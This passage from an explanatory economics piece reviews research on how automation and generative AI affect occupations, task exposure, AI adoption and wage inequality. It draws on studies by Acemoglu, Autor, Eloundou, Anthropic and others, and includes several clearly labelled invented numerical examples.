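One way around this problem is to follow groups of similar people, whatever jobs they end up in. Acemoglu and Restrepo did this in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), dividing American workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race and whether they were born in the country. They estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over since 1980. The estimate combines the industries the group worked in, how much routine work it did there, and how far automation had reduced each industry's labor share.

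Groups that lost more tasks also did worse in relative pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016 to these lost tasks. The groups hit hardest were people, especially men, without a college degree who did routine work in industries that automated quickly. People with postgraduate degrees lost very little work to machines.

This is the strongest evidence that automation was a major cause of American wage inequality, though the displacement measure is indirect. The relationship held when Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for weaker unions and less competition, but controls can't rule out every other change that affected the same workers in the same industries.

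Their estimates show little wage polarization in the lower half of the wage scale. In the figures Acemoglu and Loebbing take from them, automation raised the wage at the 90th percentile by about 17 percent relative to the median. The 30th percentile did worst, but it lost only about 3 percent relative to the median and 2 percent relative to the 10th percentile. Automation therefore mainly raised top wages relative to everyone else's, which fits the American record better than the idea that the lowest-paid workers also gained much ground on the middle.

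### Why machines started in the middle

Machines at first replaced few of the lowest-paid workers, partly because, as Acemoglu and Loebbing argue, replacing cheap labor saves little. Their work was also hard to automate because it relies on tacit knowledge. People see and grasp objects without being able to state the rules they follow, so programmers couldn't write instructions for a machine to clean a hotel room.

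Wages can affect how much employers automate. When the US government ended a program for Mexican farmworkers, shutting out about half a million of them, farms replaced some of their labor with machines. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, a better-educated workforce can have a similar effect. Low-skilled workers become scarcer, so their wages rise, and machines that were too expensive become worth buying. The lowest wages still rise overall, but less than they would have without the extra automation.

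As long as machines do only the tasks in the middle of the range, cheaper capital leads them to take over tasks on both sides. Relative pay falls most for the workers closest to the automated tasks. Gains among more skilled workers rise with skill, while losses among less skilled workers are smallest for the least skilled. The result is both job and wage polarization.

Where automation spreads next depends on which tasks people do best relative to machines. If both the least and the most skilled workers do better relative to machines in the most complex tasks than in the simplest ones, automation eventually takes over the simplest tasks. Each further advance then widens pay gaps across the whole pay scale. If both groups do better relative to machines in the simplest tasks, automation spreads to the most complex tasks instead. If the least skilled do better in simple tasks and the most skilled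 in complex ones, automation can stay in tasks of medium complexity indefinitely.

Acemoglu and Loebbing fitted their model to the period from 1980 to 2016, when the real cost of equipment and software fell by 79 percent. In the fitted model, automation spreads toward low-paid work. Another 79 percent fall would therefore increase inequality more than the first did, because more of the displacement would affect low-paid workers.

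### What changes when programs learn from examples

Conventional programs could take over some work that people couldn't fully explain how to do. Autor, Levy and Murnane noted two ways to achieve this. Engineers can simplify the surroundings, for example by having windshields always arrive in the same position so that the robot fitting them doesn't have to find one in a pile. They can also leave out the difficult part. Cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions although they couldn't verify a signature or make conversation while counting out the money.

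But neither method helped much with work such as solving a new problem or making a persuasive argument, and few programs could do either in 2003. According to a footnote, neural networks, which learn patterns from data and are the basis of today's AI, had played little part in the computer revolution. Speech recognition at the time could handle words and short phrases but only rudimentary conversation.

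AI that learns from examples can do much of the non-routine cognitive work that computers had made more valuable. Computers that only searched the literature helped the lawyers who wrote the arguments, but an AI system can also write the argument. The physics calculations in Chandra and colleagues' test would also have counted as non-routine. They are the work of a highly educated occupation that gained from conventional computers because the computers did its arithmetic.

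The record of computerization is therefore a poor guide to which occupations AI will help or hurt. The economic mechanisms should carry over more reliably. For example, a program that writes contracts could lower a cleaner's pay through ripple effects. AI's full effects may also take a long time to appear. The link between computer use and changes in tasks tended to grow stronger with each decade after 1970, so a study that ended in 1980 would have missed most of the effect.

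Acemoglu and Loebbing's prediction that AI will hurt low-paid workers most is less certain, because they infer the relative strengths of people and machines from the era of conventional software and industrial equipment. Their AI simulation makes machines more productive toward both the simple and complex ends of the range of tasks. If AI instead improves much faster at complex cognitive work than robots do at simple physical work, the case in which automation spreads to the most complex tasks becomes more relevant. Skilled workers would then move into simpler tasks and compete with the people already doing them.

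In the basic version of the model, all tasks lie on a single scale of complexity, and machines do all the tasks within one continuous range. Today's AI has more uneven abilities, so the work left to people may lie at several points along the scale, with automated tasks in between.

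## Which occupations can AI reach?

AI does some expert work well and some simple work badly, so an occupation's skill level is a poor guide to how much of it AI can do. Researchers instead go through each occupation task by task and calculate an exposure score.

One widely used method comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues. They rated whether a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could help people do a task at least twice as fast. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, uses the version in which a task scores 1 if the model alone could provide that speedup, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic then averages the scores for an occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each task takes. It also calculates "observed exposure", which counts only feasible tasks that appear often enough in records of how people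 use Claude at work. Tasks count in full if Claude does them by itself and half if it helps a person do them.

The table applies both methods to a bookkeeper's 40-hour week. The hours, ratings and usage are invented.

| Work | Hours | Rating | Hours × rating | Use in the records | Hours of observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting entries | 14 | 0.5 | 7 | AI assists | 7 |
| Finding out why records disagree | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | Too little to count | 0 |
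| Writing to customers about unpaid bills | 6 | 1 | 6 | AI does it alone | 6 |
| Drafting the monthly summary | 4 | 1 | 4 | AI assists | 2 |
| Serving people at the counter | 5 | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| Taking cash and checks to the bank | 3 | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| Total | 40 | | 21 (52.5%) | | 15 (37.5%) |

The theoretical score depends heavily on how much the tasks that need extra software count. The bookkeeper's exposure is 25 percent if they don't count and 80 percent if they count in full. Eloundou and her colleagues published all three versions. The threshold is also crude. A program that cuts an hour's work to 35 minutes scores zero, while one that cuts it to 30 minutes scores the same as one that cuts it to a second. The ratings also describe the AI of early 2023, which was far less capable than today's.

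### Predictions before ChatGPT

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Machine-learning researchers had judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. A statistical model then extended these judgments to 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one required. It put the probability of automation for bookkeeping clerks at 98 percent.

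Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied in 2016 that people with the same job title often do different things. Using surveys in which workers described their own tasks, they estimated that only 9 percent of jobs were at high risk. A bookkeeper who spends half the day talking to clients is much harder to replace than one who only enters figures. In *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues note that the AI tools of the 2010s caused similar fears of job losses but had no widespread effect on employment.

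Later researchers tried to measure exposure to AI more directly. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues (2018) rated how suitable work was for machine learning. Michael Webb (2020) compared descriptions of job tasks with the text of patents. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2021) linked the abilities each occupation requires to what AI systems had been shown to do.

### Who uses AI at work

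A survey of American workers shows how these predictions compare with actual use. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) questioned about 5,000 adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which tasks they did and which of those they regularly used AI for.

By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Another survey, reported in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), put the figure in the mid-to-high 30s at the end of 2025. Both estimates could be too low because people may not notice AI built into other software.

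AI use was highest among computer and information research scientists, at 87 percent, and was about 80 percent among public relations specialists, financial advisors and chief executives. It was lowest among animal caretakers, at 5 percent, and was 11 percent among hotel and household cleaners. More than four-fifths of occupations had a usage rate above 20 percent, but only about 15 percent had a rate above 70 percent. No single task had a usage rate as high as 70 percent.

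The older exposure scores differ greatly in how well they predict these rates:

| Measure | Variation in AI use between occupations that it explains |
|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 0.6% |
| Webb | 23% |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 53% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, tasks that need extra software not counted | 4.5% |
| The same, such tasks counted half | 40% |
| The same, such tasks counted in full | 50% |

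The strictest version of Eloundou's measure probably does so badly because it leaves out many tools that AI products now include, such as web search and file access.

Even the best scores are far off for some occupations. Based on the most generous version of Eloundou's measure, 54 percent of receptionists should use AI, but only 7.6 percent do. Bank tellers and medical secretaries also use it much less than predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidentiality rules and standardized procedures may prevent these workers from using AI, or that they have little incentive to try it. Chief executives and computer scientists use it more than predicted, perhaps because they have more freedom to decide how to work. Some gaps may be noise, because the comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, where a rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 22 points. Noise may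 partly explain why 61 percent of construction equipment operators appear to use AI, when the prediction was 20 percent.

Occupation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in whether individual workers use AI. Much of the rest seems to come from personal habits. People who use AI for some tasks are more likely to use it for others, and those who started at least six months earlier use it for more tasks. Use will therefore probably keep spreading within occupations even if AI stops improving.

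### Why two measures disagree

AI companies can also draw evidence from records of what people ask their models to do. Anthropic compared these records with the theoretical scores and found that AI could speed up tasks making up 94 percent of work in computing and mathematics, but that observed exposure was only 33 percent. The gap is wider in architecture and engineering, where theoretical exposure is 85 percent and observed exposure is about 4 percent (Euronews, 2026).

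The records and the survey rank some occupations very differently. The first column of figures below comes from Anthropic's list of the most exposed occupations, as CBS News reported it, and the second from Bick and colleagues.

| Occupation | Observed exposure | Share of workers who use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 75% | 81% |
| Customer service representatives | 70% | 30% |
| Data entry keyers | 67% | 27% |
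| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 65% | 79% |
| Information security analysts | 49% | 85% |

Of these five occupations, information security analysts have the lowest observed exposure but are the most likely to use AI. Customer service representatives are near the top in observed exposure but near the bottom in likelihood of using AI.

The main reason is that the first column measures tasks, while the second measures people. If a phone company installs a program that answers customers' questions, AI is doing customer service work even if none of the representatives use it. Anthropic increasingly sees such work in requests that other companies' software sends to Claude. The survey would miss this work because it asks workers only about the tasks they still do. High observed exposure combined with low use by workers may therefore be a warning sign that employers are using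 AI in place of their staff rather than as a tool for them.

The records are also hard to translate into occupations. The number of AI conversations about a task depends on how many people do the task, what share of them use AI for it, and how many conversations each of them has. Suppose 10,000 teachers write lesson plans, and 20 percent of them use AI for it, each having one conversation a week. Another 1,000 programmers fix software, and 60 percent of them use AI for it, each having ten conversations a week. Software then accounts for 6,000 of the 8,000 weekly conversations, although more than three times as many teachers as programmers use AI.

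AI companies usually don't know their users' jobs, so a lawyer who asks for help with the wording of a contract may be counted as someone editing a document. Bick and colleagues report that more than 15 percent of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's data were classified as editing written materials, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers. The ten most common tasks make up 46 to 61 percent of AI use in the records of three companies, but only 22 percent in the survey.

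A third approach is to ask people how much of their work AI could do by itself. Anthropic (2026) did this for the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, and matched the answers of about 9,700 users to their activity. The users' estimates were generally higher than observed exposure but lower than theoretical exposure. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. These are frequent users, and about 30 percent of them work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers. The general public would therefore probably give lower figures.

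### Pay, education and sex

Exposure to AI tends to rise with pay and education. Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of American workers with the 30 percent who had no observed exposure, such as cooks, mechanics and bartenders. The most exposed workers earned 47 percent more on average, and 17.4 percent of them had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed workers. The most exposed workers were also 16 percentage points more likely to be women.

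In the estimates that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, 5.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 0.4 percent in low-income countries, where fewer people work in offices. In high-income countries, 8.5 percent of women's jobs are highly exposed, compared with 3.9 percent of men's.

But women seem to use AI less than men do. In a 2024 survey reported by VentureBeat, men were more likely to use it at work. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, women made up only 12 percent of the users whose answers the company matched to their activity. They also handed whole tasks to Claude less often than men did, even men in similar occupations. Women's exposure and use probably differ partly because women hold most clerical jobs, where exposure is high but few workers use AI.

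Conventional computers mostly replaced routine work, which was concentrated in middle-wage jobs, and helped many of the graduates whose work AI can now do. Robots affect a third group. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), workers exposed to robots are more likely to be men and to have less education and lower pay. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, but nursing and general repair are not.

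Physical tasks make up 34 percent of all working hours in the United States, and robots can already do three-quarters of these tasks, though mostly in limited settings. Together, robots and language models could do tasks that take up about 80 percent of working time. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people in only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling at past rates, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. AI could shorten that time by helping engineers design cheaper robots. Until then, automation is more likely to spread among office workers than among cleaners, which favors the case in Acemoglu and Loebbing's model where machines move toward complex tasks.

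### Why exposure does not show who loses

The economist Alan Blinder estimated that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad. Anthropic points out that most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later. An estimate of what employers could do is of little use in predicting what they will find worthwhile or how customers will respond.

Connecting an AI to a firm's records may be expensive even when the AI is cheap. Suppose the connection costs $50,000 and saves each bookkeeper 500 hours a year. At the median wage of $24.36 an hour, a firm with one bookkeeper would recover the cost in about four years and a firm with 20 in less than three months, even though the bookkeepers in both firms are equally exposed to AI.

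The law can also prevent AI from taking over a task. Eloundou and her colleagues gave authorizing drug refills their highest exposure rating. Anthropic agrees that a language model could speed this up, but has not seen Claude do it. However good the software is, a pharmacy needs authorization from someone legally allowed to give it. Unreliability also limits automation, because someone still has to check the software's work.

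Whether AI assists or replaces people can depend on the product they use. In Anthropic's data from 2026, a typical conversation that produced a blog post or article in Claude's chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, where the AI works more independently, the typical user gave a single instruction. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) separates work that people may delegate to AI from work they do with it. Anthropic found that people went back and forth with Claude about 1.5 times as much on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as on tasks from the worst-paid third. This suggests that AI often assists highly paid workers, but a manager who writes a report with Claude may no longer need the junior analyst who used to draft it.

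How the exposed tasks are spread within an occupation also matters. Menaka Hampole and colleagues argued in 2025 that higher average exposure lowers demand for workers, but that the loss is smaller if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can spend more time on the others. An accountant whose software prepares every tax form can spend the time advising clients, while someone whose job is only to prepare the forms has no other task to switch to.

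Finally, exposure scores leave out how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose AI halves the working time needed for both websites and tax returns. A web designer who used to build 100 sites a year at 40 hours each might find customers for 250 cheaper ones, which would raise total work from 4,000 to 5,000 hours. But most households file only one tax return a year, however cheap it is. If a tax preparer's orders rise from 100 to 110 and the time per return falls from four hours to two, total work drops from 400 to 220 hours. The two occupations could have the same exposure score, even though web design would need more workers and tax preparation far fewer.

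## Does AI narrow or widen the pay gaps between workers?

Everyone in an occupation has the same exposure score, but AI can help some of them far more than others. Most early studies found that weaker workers gained more. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents. They found that the agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, while novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 to 34 percent more. According to Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, the most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work declined a little.

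Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran an online experiment with 444 college-educated professionals, some of whom could use ChatGPT for a writing task. Those with ChatGPT finished sooner, and their texts scored 0.45 standard deviations higher in quality. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would lift an average writer above about two-thirds of the people working without AI. People who had written worse at the start gained more.

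Trials with consultants and programmers had similar results. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited AI, using it improved the quality of work by about 43 percent for consultants who had started out weaker and 17 percent for those in the top half. In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, Cui and colleagues found that a coding assistant increased the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, with larger gains for less experienced developers.

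The people in these studies were more alike than workers in general, because an employer or a college had already selected them. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina with very different amounts of schooling. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss, used several documents to work out what had gone wrong in a business, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. Good answers earned up to about $18. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

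Without AI, better-educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than less-educated ones. AI raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations among the less educated and 0.834 among the better educated. This cut the gap to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size. Scores remained spread out, so the gap didn't shrink just because everyone reached the top mark. The better educated kept a small lead partly because they wrote more detailed prompts.

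Immediately afterward, everyone answered questions about the same business problem without AI. Those who had used it did no worse than the rest, and the less educated did slightly better, but a gap of 0.200 standard deviations between more and less educated participants reappeared. Participants who relied heavily on AI did well on the main task even if they made little effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard. This suggests that some learned from the assistant, though a test on the same day can't show how years of using AI would affect people's skills.

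### When the stronger worker gains more

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of AI's effect on inequality in output. Inequality fell in seven of them and rose in the other three, which covered investment analysis, debating and entrepreneurship. In the entrepreneurship study, an AI business adviser had no clear average effect on the revenue and profits of Kenyan entrepreneurs, because the stronger ones gained and the weaker ones lost.

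The evidence on programmers is divided. Using data on more than 160,000 developers, Daniotti and colleagues found that AI mostly made experienced developers more productive and did little for those early in their careers. An earlier version of the study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), found that less experienced programmers nonetheless used AI more. When Italy banned ChatGPT, less experienced programmers there worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced ones slowed down slightly on routine tasks, according to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Trials usually set a well-defined task, but in daily work a programmer also has to decide what to build and whether the AI's code fits the rest of the project, which takes experience.

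Benzell and Myers explain the mixed results with a model in which a job has two tasks and people use AI for a task only if it does that task better than they do. Suppose a financial adviser's output is the square root of the product of their calculation and advice skills, and AI can only calculate. The table compares two invented pairs of advisers as AI improves. In the first pair, the strong adviser is better at both tasks (9 in calculation and 16 in advice, against 4 and 9). In the second, the strong adviser gives excellent advice but calculates badly (4 and 25, against 9 and 4).

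| AI's skill at calculation | First pair: strong, weak | Gap | Second pair: strong, weak | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12, 6 | 6 | 10, 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 12, 9 | 3 | 15, 6 | 9 |
| 25 | 20, 15 | 5 | 25, 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 40, 30 | 10 | 50, 20 | 30 |

In the first pair, AI initially helps only the weak adviser, and the gap halves. Once AI calculates better than both advisers, they differ only in the quality of their advice, and each further improvement in calculation adds more to the strong adviser's output. The gap then grows until it is larger than it was without AI. In the second pair, the strong adviser benefits first, so the gap widens from the start.

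Whether the first pair shows a reversal depends on how one measures inequality. Benzell and Myers use the difference in output. The ratio of the two outputs falls from 2 to 1.33 and then stays there, so a measure such as the 90–10 ratio would not show a reversal. It would show one if good calculations did less to make up for poor advice, because the difference in advice would then matter more as calculation became abundant.

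Hiring can make the second pattern more common inside firms than in the workforce as a whole. A firm that turns away people who are bad at both tasks ends up with some who are good only at calculation and others who are good only at advice, so a result from one company may not apply to the whole economy. The model also assumes that people know when AI is better than they are, but the losses of the weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs suggest that some people don't.

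### From productivity to pay

AI can raise a worker's output without raising their pay. Suppose a novice support agent resolves two issues an hour and earns $20, while an expert resolves three and earns $30. With AI, the novice resolves 2.68 and the expert still resolves three, so the expert is worth only 12 percent more to the employer than the novice. The pay gap would shrink to match if the novice's wage rose to $26.80 or if the expert's fell to $22.40. The novice is more likely to get a raise if customers have many more issues to resolve or if other employers compete for support agents. If the number of issues is fixed, the company needs fewer agents, and competition from those who lose their jobs may push down the pay of the rest.

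Trials also compare people who do the same task, as Lichtinger points out, while many of the pay gaps in an economy are between people who do different ones. AI can narrow the gaps within an office occupation and still widen those between office workers and everyone else. An invented example has two analysts and a care assistant:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker analyst's pay | $80,000 | $120,000 |
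| Stronger analyst's pay | $120,000 | $140,000 |
| Care assistant's pay | $30,000 | $32,000 |
| Stronger analyst's pay ÷ weaker analyst's | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Average analyst's pay ÷ care assistant's | 3.3 | 4.1 |

A trial with the two analysts would correctly find that AI narrows the gap between them. But it would not measure the gap between the analysts and the care assistant, whose work AI barely affects.

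Beginners and senior staff often do different tasks. A first-year lawyer drafts memos, while a partner advises clients and plans strategy. If researchers ask both to write the same memo with AI, the beginner may gain more, but in a real firm AI may take over the memos and not the partner's work. Trials that give workers an AI tool also can't measure whether employers would hire fewer of them. According to Lichtinger, employers that adopted generative AI have cut junior employment relative to other firms.

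### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

AI can also change who is able to do a job. Autor and Thompson (2024), in *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, compared two occupations that prevent collisions. The median crossing guard in the United States earns $36,370 a year, and the median air traffic controller earns $137,380. Crossing guards save lives, but employers don't have to pay them much because almost anyone can do the job with little training. Jobs that require expertise pay well partly because fewer people can do them.

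In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson model automation by assuming that everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over, and that people who can do hard tasks can also do easy ones. Suppose a paralegal's job consists of indexing documents, which takes a week to learn, and drafting motions, which takes two years. If software does the indexing, paralegals spend all their time on drafting. People who can't draft well have to leave, and the rest earn more. If software does the drafting instead, anyone with a week's training can apply, and pay falls. The rise in bookkeepers' pay and the fall in stock clerks' pay after 1980 fit this pattern.

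Autor and Thompson tested the model on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify the tasks that had disappeared or been added. They estimated how much expertise each task required from the words in its description, because rare words that belong to one field, such as engineering or plumbing, tend to indicate expert work. Relative pay rose in occupations that lost easy tasks or gained hard ones, and fell in those that lost hard tasks or gained easy ones. These changes in expertise moved employment in the opposite direction from pay.

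Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment could also fall if bookkeepers become more productive but customers don't want much more bookkeeping than they already buy. Limited demand would not explain why pay fell and employment rose in occupations that lost their hardest tasks.

AI can take over both kinds of task. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that the same technology can therefore raise the barriers to some elite occupations while making other work accessible to more people. Klein Teeselink and Carey found some evidence for this in job postings from 39 countries. After ChatGPT's release, advertised wages rose where automation raised the expertise an occupation required, but not where automation lowered it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, cite this finding as support for their own measures of expertise.

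### A forecast of smaller pay gaps

The most detailed forecast that AI will reduce wage inequality comes from Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. Workers in their model have manual, math, social, technical and verbal skills, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Every year from age 25 to 64, they choose an occupation based on its pay, the cost of switching and what they would learn there. If a worker's skill falls short of what a task requires, the worker's productivity in that task is multiplied by

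exp(−0.044 × shortfall²)

A shortfall of one point lowers productivity by 4 percent, two points by 16 percent and three points by 33 percent.

AI can augment, automate or simplify a task. In the model, augmentation makes everyone more productive by the same percentage, while simplification helps only people whose skills fall short of what the task requires. If AI lowers the verbal skill a task requires from 5 to 4, a worker with a skill of 3 becomes 14 percent more productive, one with a skill of 4 becomes 4 percent more productive, and one with a skill of 5 gains nothing.

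To measure these changes, Althoff and Reichardt asked several language models to rate about 19,500 tasks from O*NET. The models estimated which skills each task requires with and without AI, how much time AI saves, and whether AI can do the task alone. The economists estimated how skills affect pay and career choices from a US survey that tested young people's abilities and recorded their jobs and wages until 2022. They considered three speeds of AI progress:

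| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can do alone | 14% | 22% | 37% |
| Change in the 90–10 ratio | −13% | −24% | −33% |

In the moderate scenario, a 90–10 ratio of 5 would fall to 3.8. Average wages would rise by 28 percent, but the wages of the best-paid 1 percent of workers would hardly rise. Augmentation alone would raise average wages by 22 percent and automation alone by 8 percent. Simplification alone would lower them by 3 percent, because people learn less from easier work. Average verbal skill would fall from 3.58 to 3.34. Yet simplification accounts for the entire fall in inequality, and without it the 90–10 ratio would rise slightly.

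Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and math skills keep much of theirs. Relative to other degrees, those in engineering, mechanics and architecture become more valuable, and those in law, political science and philosophy become less valuable. Total pay rises by about half in construction and in building cleaning and maintenance, but falls in office administration and in business and finance.

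An occupation can grow while its average pay falls. In the model, employment in architecture, engineering and science grows the most and average wages there fall the most, because simplification lets less skilled people do the work. The average falls partly because of these newcomers, so each engineer doesn't necessarily take a pay cut. Cleaning loses workers but has the largest increase in average pay. Telemarketers fare badly because AI can do all 12 of their tasks, which leaves little to simplify.

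Radiology may already show the effects of simplification. Two-thirds of US radiology departments use AI. Between 2016 and 2024, the number of radiologists grew by 23 percent and their pay by 30 percent, while across all occupations employment grew by 10 percent and pay by 37 percent. Strong demand alone would normally have raised radiologists' relative pay, so something probably made their work easier to supply. AI is one possibility, but more training places would have a similar effect.

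Job advertisements provide broader evidence. Before 2022, the expertise employers asked for followed similar trends in occupations that AI was predicted to simplify a lot and those it was predicted to simplify little. After ChatGPT's release, it fell sharply in the first group. This supports the idea that AI lowers skill requirements, but employers can change the wording of an advertisement without changing whom they hire.

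### What the forecast depends on

The 28 percent rise in average wages depends on everyone adopting AI at no cost. In another version of the model, a firm adopts AI for a worker only if the benefit outweighs the cost of training and reorganization. Althoff and Reichardt inferred this cost from who used AI at work in 2024. It came to 22 percent of output for the workers who learn most easily and 28 percent for those who learn least easily. With this cost included, the 90–10 ratio falls by 15 percent instead of 24, and average wages rise by only 0.3 percent.

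Almost all of the average gain disappears because the estimated cost is about as large as the benefit, and firms in the model pay it for as long as they use AI. In reality, much of the cost of training and reorganization comes at the start, and Althoff and Reichardt expect adoption to get cheaper, so 0.3 percent probably understates the long-run gain.

Other assumptions make the forecast outdated or too optimistic. Its main ratings of AI's abilities came from Qwen 2.5, a language model released in 2024. The forecast also uses Acemoglu's low estimate of a 27 percent cost saving on automated tasks. It assumes no unemployment, so even though some occupations lose more than half their workers, everyone who leaves finds another job. It also leaves out income from capital, so a smaller gap in wages need not mean a smaller gap in total income.

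### Colleagues who win and lose

Even if the average outcome is good, two people in the same job can fare very differently. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, explain this by the way AI changes the mix of tasks in a job. When AI takes over one task, people spend more time on the others. They gain if they are better at the remaining tasks than at the one they lost. On top of any change that affects the whole occupation, a worker's wage changes (in logarithms) by

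share of time on the automated task × (average skill in the remaining tasks − skill in the automated task)

Suppose Carla and Dan are administrative assistants who spend 40 percent of their time on documents and 60 percent on coordinating people, so their AI exposure scores are identical. On a log scale, Carla's skills are 1.0 with documents and 0.5 with people, while Dan's are 0.25 and 1.0. Weighted by time, both average 0.7, so they earn the same. Once AI handles the documents, Carla's log wage changes by 0.4 × (0.5 − 1.0) = −0.2, a fall of 18 percent, and Dan's changes by 0.4 × (1.0 − 0.25) = 0.3, a rise of 35 percent.

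Freund and Mann grouped O*NET's tasks into 38 types and estimated people's skill at each from their careers and wages. For example, they inferred that an economist's coding skill was too low to make software engineering the better choice. They then assumed that language models automate the tasks with high exposure scores, which mostly involve processing information. In the paper's 2025 version, office workers who excel at those tasks lose out and tend to leave, while colleagues who are better with customers stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who move into these jobs once AI does the part they couldn't do well.

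The 2025 version holds the prices of what each occupation produces fixed. In the June 2026 version, Freund and Mann let these prices adjust. Wages then rise on average for people who start in occupations with low exposure, because AI frees them to focus on what they do best. Wages fall on average for people who start in highly exposed occupations, where AI takes over what many workers do best. But people who stay in highly exposed occupations see both the biggest gains and the biggest losses. Many of those who lose stay because the jobs they would most likely move to have lost value for them too.

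In Freund and Mann's model, low-paid workers do slightly better overall than high-paid ones, but the differences are only a few percent. Althoff and Reichardt forecast a much larger narrowing of the pay gap. The results differ partly because AI in Freund and Mann's model takes over tasks without making any of the remaining ones easier.

### When AI changes similar jobs together

*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) studies how far workers can escape the effects of AI by changing occupation. A data analyst could most easily move into financial analysis or market research, but AI affects those jobs too. A move into management would offer more protection but require different skills.

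Fan measured how much cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill 306 occupations require, and used data from 1980 to 2010 to estimate how readily people changed occupations when relative wages changed. Assuming every move is equally easy, a 1 percent rise in an occupation's relative wage increases its relative employment by about 3 percent. When the estimate accounts for skills, the increase is nearly 5 percent between occupations that rely on cognitive skills, but only about 1 percent between occupations that rely on different skills.

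When demand for an occupation's workers falls, their relative wage falls by 20 to 50 percent as much. If demand for analysts fell by 20 percent, for example, their relative wage would fall by 4 to 10 percent. Workers hit by earlier automation recovered only about a fifth of their wage losses by changing occupation. Office workers may do somewhat better because cognitive skills transfer more easily than manual ones.

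The effect on wages also depends on how fast automation happens. Since 1985, shifts in employment have absorbed about two-thirds of the changes in demand caused by automation. If AI caused changes of the same size by 2030, employment shifts would at first absorb less than a third, and wages in the exposed occupations would drop sharply.

These are losses relative to other workers, because Fan's calculations leave out productivity gains that could raise everyone's wages. They also don't imply a higher 90–10 ratio, because many of the exposed occupations pay well. Losses in those occupations could narrow the gap between high and low earners, as they do in the model that International Monetary Fund economists Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli present in *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025).

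### Why the forecasts differ

Fan's results suggest that Althoff and Reichardt understate how hard the transition would be for workers. In their model, it is as easy for a clerk to become a carpenter as a receptionist, apart from the effect of missing skills on productivity. If moves between different kinds of work are as rare as Fan estimates, many office workers will not move into the growing construction jobs. They may instead compete for the remaining office jobs and push down pay there.

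The forecasts also disagree about social skills, which become less valuable in Althoff and Reichardt's model but more valuable in Freund and Mann's. If AI only processes information, people spend more time dealing with each other, and those who do it well earn more. But social skills are worth less if AI can also make up for a lack of them, for example by telling a shy employee how to handle an angry customer.

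Hosseini and Lichtinger also account for AI lowering skill requirements, but unlike Althoff and Reichardt, they find that AI widens pay gaps overall in their basic model. In that model, people can work only in occupations for which they are fully qualified. AI saves more time in more expert occupations, which widens pay gaps, while lower requirements let more people in, which narrows them. The first effect is larger because few people are close to qualifying for the most expert jobs, so even a big reduction in the requirements brings in few competitors. If surgeons needed eight years of training instead of twelve, hardly any office workers would become surgeons.

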